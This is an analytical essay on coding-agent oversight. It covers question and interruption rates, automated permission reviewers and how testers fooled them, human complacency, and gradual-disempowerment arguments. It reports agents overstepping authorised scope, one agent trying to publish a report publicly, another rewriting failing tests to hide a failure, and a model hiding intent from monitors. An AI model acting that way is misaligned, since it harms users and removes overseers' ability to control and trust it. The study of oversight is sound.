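Agents' questions increase faster than interruptions as tasks get harder, so a dataset of mostly easy tasks would have relatively few questions. SWE-chat may well have easier tasks, since its median turn lasts about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data. But its 3% question rate is well below even the roughly 8% that Anthropic's figures imply for the simplest tasks, so task complexity can't fully explain the difference unless the two studies also counted questions differently. Anthropic published the prompt that Claude used to rate the complexity of tool calls on the public API.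 A researcher could adapt it to sort SWE-chat sessions by complexity, then compare sessions of similar complexity across the two datasets.

SWE-chat's users, who installed a new logging tool and published their sessions, are probably experienced with agents. Yet their interruption rate is close to that of beginners in Anthropic's data, where experienced users interrupt more. Experience could still lower the question rate, since people who write precise instructions leave the agent less to ask about, and some may have told it not to ask. Dropping Entire's own repository, or the heaviest users, and recalculating would be an easy way to test part of this. Public logs can't show how the same developers would behave on private company code.

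The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they counted questions differently. Baumann and colleagues use a call to AskUserQuestion as their example of an agent stopping for clarification, and they appear to have counted these calls. That count misses questions asked in ordinary prose, which the labels in Anthropic's study could pick up. Claude's listed reasons for stopping include requests for passwords, approval and test results, and an agent might type many of these as ordinary text.

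Claude may also have labelled too generously. Coding agents often finish a job with an offer such as "Would you like me to add tests as well?", and a model could label that as presenting the user with a choice, the most common reason on the list. Anthropic has since said that its labelling tool is sensitive to the wording of the researcher's question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even if the evidence is thin. Both documents concern later studies. In the February study, Claude could answer "other" or "not inferable", and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could, which should have limited such errors.

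In SWE-chat, interruptions exceed questions by about 1.4 percentage points, so the order would reverse if Claude Code asked a question in prose, without using the tool, in about one more turn out of every seventy. To test this, a model could read the agent's closing messages in the public logs, and a person could check a sample to separate real questions from polite offers. If the order did reverse, the two datasets would agree on which event is more common, but the agent would still be asking in perhaps one turn in twenty, while users pushed back on between a quarter and two-thirds of their prompts.

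## The view that an automated reviewer should handle most stops

If agents asked more questions, people would have more stops to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic think people already have too many, mainly because of approval requests. People grant nearly all of these requests, so the companies argue that the stops take up time and prevent little harm. Both now offer an automated reviewer, a second AI model that decides in the user's place. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. Anthropic previewed auto mode in March and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August.

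### Why not leave it to the user?

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present OpenAI's case for automated review. They argue that approval prompts reduce security because of how users respond to them. Some users avoid the prompts by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, and others by writing very broad approval rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Other users keep clicking "approve" without understanding what they are approving.

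Anthropic's customers do much the same. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all prompts turned off, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some independent support, listing user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

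Human review takes more time as agents work for longer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, points out that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

In August, Anthropic said that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests are harmless and an attentive person would approve those too. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and since it is a model, fatigue doesn't explain that rate.

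Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when a dialog gives them something they can judge. Even so, the gap between 39% and 3% overstates the difference in attention, because users also reject plans to ask for changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes more cautiously that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

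### From request to review

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks an action like this against the user's permission rules. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder normally go ahead without review. Most other actions go to the reviewer. Anthropic said in March that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. Here the reviewer blocked the upload, and the user got a prompt asking what to do next.

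Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent works freely inside it and requests approval to go further, for instance to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the request with a condensed transcript, including tool outputs, and returns a decision with reasons. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a "materially safer" alternative or stop and ask the user.

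Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened to the action | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Needed approval, and the reviewer approved it | 713 |
| Reviewer denied it, and the agent found a safer route | 4 |
| Reviewer denied it, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the user would have faced 720 approval requests in manual mode but faced only three questions with Auto-review. That 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. The sandbox also prevented more interruptions than the reviewer did, since 93% of actions never needed approval.

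Both products limit how long an agent can keep trying. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can also approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again.

### People and the reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Planting an error gives the researcher a known right answer, which ordinary logs lack.

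The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a backup to auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

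The share of planted commands that testers caught also fell as prompts mounted, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with older research on how people supervise automation. Auto mode's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers rather than following the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

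The more serious objection is that the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database and may have cared mostly about finishing the job. A developer at work might read more carefully, though perhaps not after fifty prompts in one afternoon.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's result, since in Anthropic's March tests it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. But in the same tests, auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which an agent, trying to help, had gone beyond what the user authorised. There were only 52 of these cases, so the rate is imprecise.

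In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Willison pointed out that 11% of the planted commands still got past auto mode. But the testers let 86% through, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode to get more of them through than got past the testers. That is a large margin if ordinary users are as inattentive as the testers.

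In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, such as a request to add $12 of travel insurance. The actions were much milder than a dangerous shell command, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Still, the gap suggests that some of the failure in Anthropic's study comes from long runs of technical prompts, which a company could improve without removing the human reviewer.

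The same experiment gives less support to a compromise in which a model passes only the risky actions to the user. In the group that worked this way, the model cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and those 10 included all seven actions that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to judge every action. The prompts described each action without advising the user to refuse. A design in which the reviewer's denial stands unless the user overrides it would have stopped all seven.

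Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This avoids the problem of testers with nothing at stake, but the users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, and some of the gap will be due to that difference in work rather than to who reviewed the commands.

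Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents, ran or commissioned all the tests that favour their reviewers. Willison wants more independent confirmation that the replacement works. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Limits the user never stated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed most actions outside the intended scope when the request left that scope unclear. This result is much worse than Anthropic's 17%, but they attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

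In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks to find out why reviewers fail. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Across the tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code, and 93% in Codex.

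Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output, so the reviewer had nothing to enforce. The figures above therefore don't mean that reviewers miss most bad actions in ordinary work. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't consistently help.

When the researchers stated the limits in the requests, the reviewers approved only 8–26% of the same 132 actions and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents improved even more. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

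The user often knows whose files are in a folder, and the reviewer may have no way to find out. The agent could ask a short question ("only yours, or everyone's?") to learn which files it may act on before any action needs review. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the scope is uncertain, though they didn't measure how often agents would need to ask. An automated reviewer can replace many approvals, but it works much better if the agent asks good questions first.

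Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security. They also say it shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see its actions. Catching it would take other methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

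### What happens to the counts

Neither the interruption rate nor the question rate includes approval requests. Both rates can still change when a model answers those requests instead of a person, even if the agent and the user stay the same.

Some approval requests turn into agent questions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 potential approval requests became three questions. If an agent averages 20 actions per turn, as in Ines's session, 10,000 actions make 500 turns, and three questions add at most 0.6 percentage points to the question rate. That increase is small, but the rate among the open-source developers in SWE-chat was only about 3%. A log would record these questions as the agent choosing to consult someone, even though the agent had tried to go ahead and a reviewer had stopped it.

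By contrast, auto mode's nudge to keep working lowers the question rate, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions depend on it asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The two effects can cancel out in the overall question rate but still change which decisions people get to make.

Suppose Ines's employer had left auto mode on. In turn 4, the agent follows the nudge and chooses the mail service and the timing of the emails itself. In turn 5, the reviewer blocks the installation of the mail service's test kit, and the agent asks her about it in a dialog. Three of the ten turns still contain a question, so the question rate is still 30%. But Ines now decides whether to allow an installation command instead of making two decisions about how her website works.

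Automated review also moves some refusals out of the approval prompt. A user can refuse a command there because it is dangerous, but also because it wastes time or takes the wrong approach. At the 3% refusal rate Anthropic reports, people would have refused about 22 of OpenAI's 720 requests, whereas the reviewer denied 7. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different products. Still, the reviewers are meant to stop harmful or unauthorised actions, not harmless commands that the user merely dislikes. As with auto-approve, the user has to object to those commands by interrupting or pushing back, so interruption and pushback rates can rise even if people object no more often.

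Some interruptions may not come from people. OpenAI says that Codex itself interrupts a turn after repeated denials. Anyone counting interrupted turns in Codex logs would need to separate these from the turns a user stopped.

The dates of the sessions matter for the same reason. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July and began to replace Manual mode as the default five weeks later. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its compilers checked against the program on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions run from a script and sessions under Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

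In Codex, approval requests still go to the user by default, and OpenAI offers Auto-review as an option. Any difference between the two products' question rates in late 2026 could therefore reflect their default settings as well as their agents.

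## The view that fewer stops can hide a loss of human control

Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns in Anthropic employees' Claude Code transcripts fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of tool calls without human input grew from about 10 to 21, even though the tasks got harder. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which takes these figures from 200,000 internal transcripts, interprets them as a sign that Claude needs less human input than before. That may well be right, but the same changes would also appear if the engineers had stopped checking, and research on automation gives several reasons why people stop checking without deciding to.

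### Attention

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Automating a plant leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at the monitoring. Her evidence came from laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 rather than an experiment of her own. Even highly motivated people in these studies could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She added that making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

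The half-hour figure probably doesn't carry over to coding agents. A coding agent's screen shows a lot of activity, and problems are hard to spot because nearly all of it is fine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) comes closer to the developer's situation. It reviews experiments on complacency, the decline in how well people monitor a system once it is automated. It concludes that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Some of Anthropic's engineers work this way, with at least a few copies of Claude running at any time. The review's conclusion is also consistent with the fall in detection among Anthropic's hired testers as prompts piled up, but not with the finding that experienced users interrupt more often than beginners.

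Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. Ines's agent nearly hid a failure in a similar way when it began rewriting the failing tests. If she had been looking at another window, the agent would have reported that all the tests passed, and the log would have shown one fewer interruption.

### Skill

Watching helps only if the person can recognise a mistake. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

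Anthropic's engineers describe much the same problem. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work "the hard way". A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have spotted.

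Other engineers were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected to get them back if they needed them. Another said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. These are opinions from employees of the company that makes the product, and their answers were not anonymous, nor did the study test anyone's skills.

Two experiments from 2026 did test people. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks that used a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial,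 and debugging is the skill a supervisor most needs. Tamkin works at Anthropic, so the result runs against his employer's commercial interest.

Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the 26 AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored better anyway.

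In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some worked with a coding agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Those with the agent had built a more accurate page in less time but understood it less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a gap researchers usually call large. Among the agent's users, those who accepted its edits automatically or pasted in the task description as a prompt tended to understand least.

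Novices with the agent produced pages as accurate as the experts' but understood less of them. A manager who looked only at the finished pages, or at a log with few corrections, could not have told the two groups apart.

Neither experiment shows that developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about something new, and Balepur and colleagues measured how well students knew code they had just produced. Measuring loss would require testing experienced developers before and after some months of working with agents. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed 95 professional engineers over six months, but used questionnaires about how they saw their work. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what an AI produces. If that is becoming a job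 in its own right, people may get better at it with practice, even as they get worse at writing code by hand.

Long experience may not protect people from losing control either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking to developers losing their understanding of the code and their sense that it is their own. It treats working with AI as a learnable skill, but finds that senior developers do not reliably have it.

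### Who chooses the question

The agent's questions cover only what it chose to ask about, and an option it leaves out can matter more than the ones it offers. This is an objection to the favourable view, which is that the questions return control to a person.

When Ines's agent needed to send email, it asked her which of two mail services to use. Both would send customers' addresses to an outside company. The agent didn't ask whether the gym was willing to do that, so Ines would type in an objection only if she thought of it herself. The log would contain a question and a quick reply, which looks like good oversight. A model labelling the session might well credit the decision to Ines, which is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's finding that people make 70% of the planning decisions.

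Bainbridge also worried that operators who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". One of Anthropic's engineers said they were assertive with Claude on familiar subjects but often asked it to "be the expert and give me options" on unfamiliar ones. This is sensible, but it gives the agent the most influence over the options when the person is least able to notice a missing one.

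This argument has the weakest evidence. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that varies the options in an agent's questions and measures what people then choose. Coding is also a poor example of an agent controlling the agenda, because the user starts every turn with a message and can push back afterwards. The worry applies better to business agents that start work without a user's message. The staff who supervise those agents may have no contact with the work except through the agents' questions.

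### The precedent of driverless cars

California collected counts of this kind for more than a decade. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies that tested self-driving cars to report "disengagements" every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode, either because a failure in the technology was detected or because safety required the test driver to take control. A car that hands over control because it detects a fault is roughly like an agent asking for help, and a driver who takes control is interrupting the car.

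The reports showed the public how far each company's test cars had driven and why each disengagement occurred. The DMV advises against using them to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement, stating in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Such a ranking would be misleading. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in the centre of San Francisco. A driver whose employer wants no risks taken will take over more often than a relaxed driver, and someone has to judge whether safety required each takeover. A driver who has stopped paying attention will take over least. The reports also left out simulations and tests on private roads or in other states.

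The bigger gap was that companies no longer had to report disengagements once they had a deployment permit, which they needed to charge passengers. Driverless cars sometimes stalled in traffic, and the DMV learned of it only from the news and social media. By January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority had collected emergency calls about such cars, some of which had blocked the road for hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out the city's traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped in the road.

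The rules California adopted in April 2026 drop disengagement reports. Companies must now report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report crashes and total mileage under every kind of permit, and hard braking during tests. A test driver's takeover still counts if it follows a system failure, but not if the driver was only being cautious. The DMV expected the new measures to give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events".

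The equivalent for coding agents would be to count cases of deleted data, reversed changes and security flaws that reached users. These are harder to count than stalled cars blocking a street, because bad code can go unnoticed for months.

### From one user to institutions

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a long series of small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states now depend on human work and judgement, which gives people influence over them. As AI replaces the work, states have less reason to look after their citizens. AI systems also come to produce much of the culture. As in the case of Ines's mail services, but on the scale of a parliament,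 politicians may still formally make the decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

Turning back is also harder for an institution than for a single user. A developer who has lost track of a project can stop and read the code, but a company or country may feel unable to stop when its rivals have handed more of their decisions to AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors argues that some people will accept wealth and power now in exchange for letting an AI take over later, and that each who does puts pressure on the others.

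The best reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that the convincing versions of the disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few humans holding all the power. If AI is aligned, people still own the capital and can have AI invest it for them. Political leaders can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are losing control, and they have strong reasons to act on the answer. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power. He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since an aligned AI that is better at getting people what they want could increase their effective control.

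Kulveit answered, in what he called a "very rough response", that formal power need not be real power. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how it is spent. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than any particular person in it, and the people in charge to "just rubber-stamp" the results. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter noted that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since one of them was beheaded.

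In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of that last objection. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the organised resistance and conflict that new technologies tend to provoke.

Davidson and Jedlička both rely on people noticing the loss of control in time. Complacency and lost skill are reasons to doubt that they will, but these are findings about individuals at a screen, and a society has more ways to notice, such as people losing their jobs. Jedlička's objection therefore seems strong against the claim that everyone would gradually lose power without anyone resisting. It is weaker against Kulveit's point about officials, who might not notice the loss because they could sign documents for years before trying to refuse one.

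### Checking the result and taking back the work

Davidson's point about aligned AI also applies to a single user. Someone who delegates to a reliable agent may have more control over the outcome, because more of what they wanted gets done. If this reply is right, the user loses nothing important by handing over the individual steps, as long as they can still check the result and take back the work.

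Anthropic's engineers mostly delegate with the first of those conditions in mind. They prefer to give Claude tasks they can check easily, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could follow a computer's decisions as it made them, and thought a person could only judge whether they were acceptable overall. In software, that overall judgment is often sufficient. Ines can test her waiting list by joining it. But she can't find a security hole that way, and the higher rate of vulnerabilities in SWE-chat's vibe-coded work suggests that such problems do get through.

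Taking back the work needs time as well as skill. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. But she did not object to shutting a process down where that was easy and cheap, and most coding sessions are like this. If Ines presses Esc, nothing gets worse while she reads. An agent halfway through changing a live payment system is somewhere between a coding session like hers and an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

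Balepur and colleagues came close to directly testing whether people can take work back from an agent. After the first task, all the students had to add features to their own page without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better than the rest because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. So the students could take the work back, but using the agent had made this harder than the raw scores suggest.

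Teams can maintain their ability to oversee agents in several ways. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that shared team conventions can help developers understand code, an approach that doesn't rely on one person to check everything. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes earlier research finding that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers thought that idea was ridiculous. At least one engineer at Anthropic already practises voluntarily, sometimes solving a problem alone that Claude could have handled. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest spending on training because people so rarely have to step in. By her reasoning, a team that almost never has to interrupt its agent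 has the most reason to practise working without it.

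## Do agents ask at the right moments?

An agent's question takes up a person's time whether or not it was needed, and a wrong guess can take up much more time later. To judge whether an agent asks at the right moments, we need a way to compare the time spent answering questions with the time lost to wrong guesses.

### When asking pays

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), from Microsoft Research, works out the comparison for a much simpler assistant called LookOut, which read the email a user had opened and could set up a meeting mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected value. When the probability is very high, a question only slows the user down, but when it is lower, asking is better than acting because an unwanted question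 is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment. LookOut therefore did nothing below one probability threshold, acted above a higher one, and asked in between.

A coding agent already has a task, so only the threshold between asking and acting matters. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess, q the chance that the user's answer fixes a wrong guess, and c the loss from asking. If the agent acts on its guess, the expected loss is p·L. If it asks, c is certain and the work still goes wrong with probability p·(1 − q), so the expected loss is c + p·(1 − q)·L. Asking has the lower expected loss when q·p·L is greater than c.

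Suppose a wrong guess wastes an hour of the user's time, a question takes three minutes of it, and an answer prevents a wrong guess nine times in ten. The agent should then ask when p, the chance that its guess is wrong, is above 3 ÷ (0.9 × 60), or about 5.6%. When p is 10%, a question saves 5.4 minutes on average and takes 3. When p is 4%, it saves only about 2.2 minutes. An agent whose p falls from 10% to 4% should therefore stop asking, so a falling question rate can be correct.

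Higher stakes lower the threshold. When Ines asked for a script to delete old bookings, she might have had to spend ten hours restoring data if the agent had guessed wrong about what "old" meant. With L at 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.6%, so the agent should ask even if it is 99% sure. An agent shows calibrated deference when it asks as often as the likelihood and severity of its own errors warrant, and no more.

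The rule fails if the agent misjudges p. An agent that puts p at 2% when it is really 50% stays silent, and loses the user 24 minutes on average each time. An agent that makes the opposite mistake asks needlessly, which wastes at most three minutes per question. Overconfidence is therefore the worse error whenever a wrong guess wastes much more time than a question does. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves a related result for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger model. How far the agent's costs exceed the ideal depends on how accurately it estimates its own chance of success, and the worst estimates are the "confidently wrong" ones.

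### Timing and competing questions

Some questions are worthless however likely the agent is to be wrong. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no value if it doesn't change what the agent believes, what it is allowed to do, or which action is best. The paper also warns that a fixed probability threshold is not optimal in general, because decisions differ in more than the probability of error. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant instead estimates the value of asking and of acting, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

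The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and gave it to the agent at a set point. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal solved 40% of tasks. Agents that learned it 10% of the way through solved 78%, almost as many as with complete instructions. Those that learned it 30% of the way through solved 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped.

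In terms of the rule, q falls as the work proceeds, because an answer can't undo everything the agent has built on a wrong guess. The benefit of supplying missing information about inputs, such as which data to use, declined more gradually. Agents that received it early solved 46% of tasks, compared with 33% for agents that never received it and 25% for those that received it near the end. Some of these groups contained very few tasks, so the decline is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

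The researchers then let three models from late 2025 ask questions whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point. Both are far too late if the missing information is the goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

When one person runs several agents at once, each question delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that share one person and can also search for the missing information themselves. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the person can answer while it continues. They proved that no policy that treats each task separately can be optimal. In simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared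 with three standard rules for when to ask. The reduction is likely to be smaller in practice, because the model assumes that the chances of finding the information are known and that people always answer correctly. Even so, the best time to ask can depend on the other tasks, so a log of one session may not contain enough information to judge whether the agent asked at the right time.

### A test with planted gaps

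To find out whether agents notice when they need to ask, researchers have to know what information the agent was missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, created these gaps deliberately. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve. Half were changes to real software projects, and half were questions that the agent had to answer by writing a database query. Trained annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

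In 42% of the gaps, the agent lacks a fact it needs. For example, one task involves counting "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that users would define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names southern ones.

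An agent finds most of these gaps only by working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had only the written request for each database task, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. Another language model plays the human. It returns the missing information if the question targets a planted gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without the tool, so agents are unlikely to succeed by guessing.

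Recall is the share of gaps an agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, or twice their product divided by their sum, which penalises an agent that finds gaps by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, of which only four target a gap, each resolving a different one, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%.

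| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
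| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

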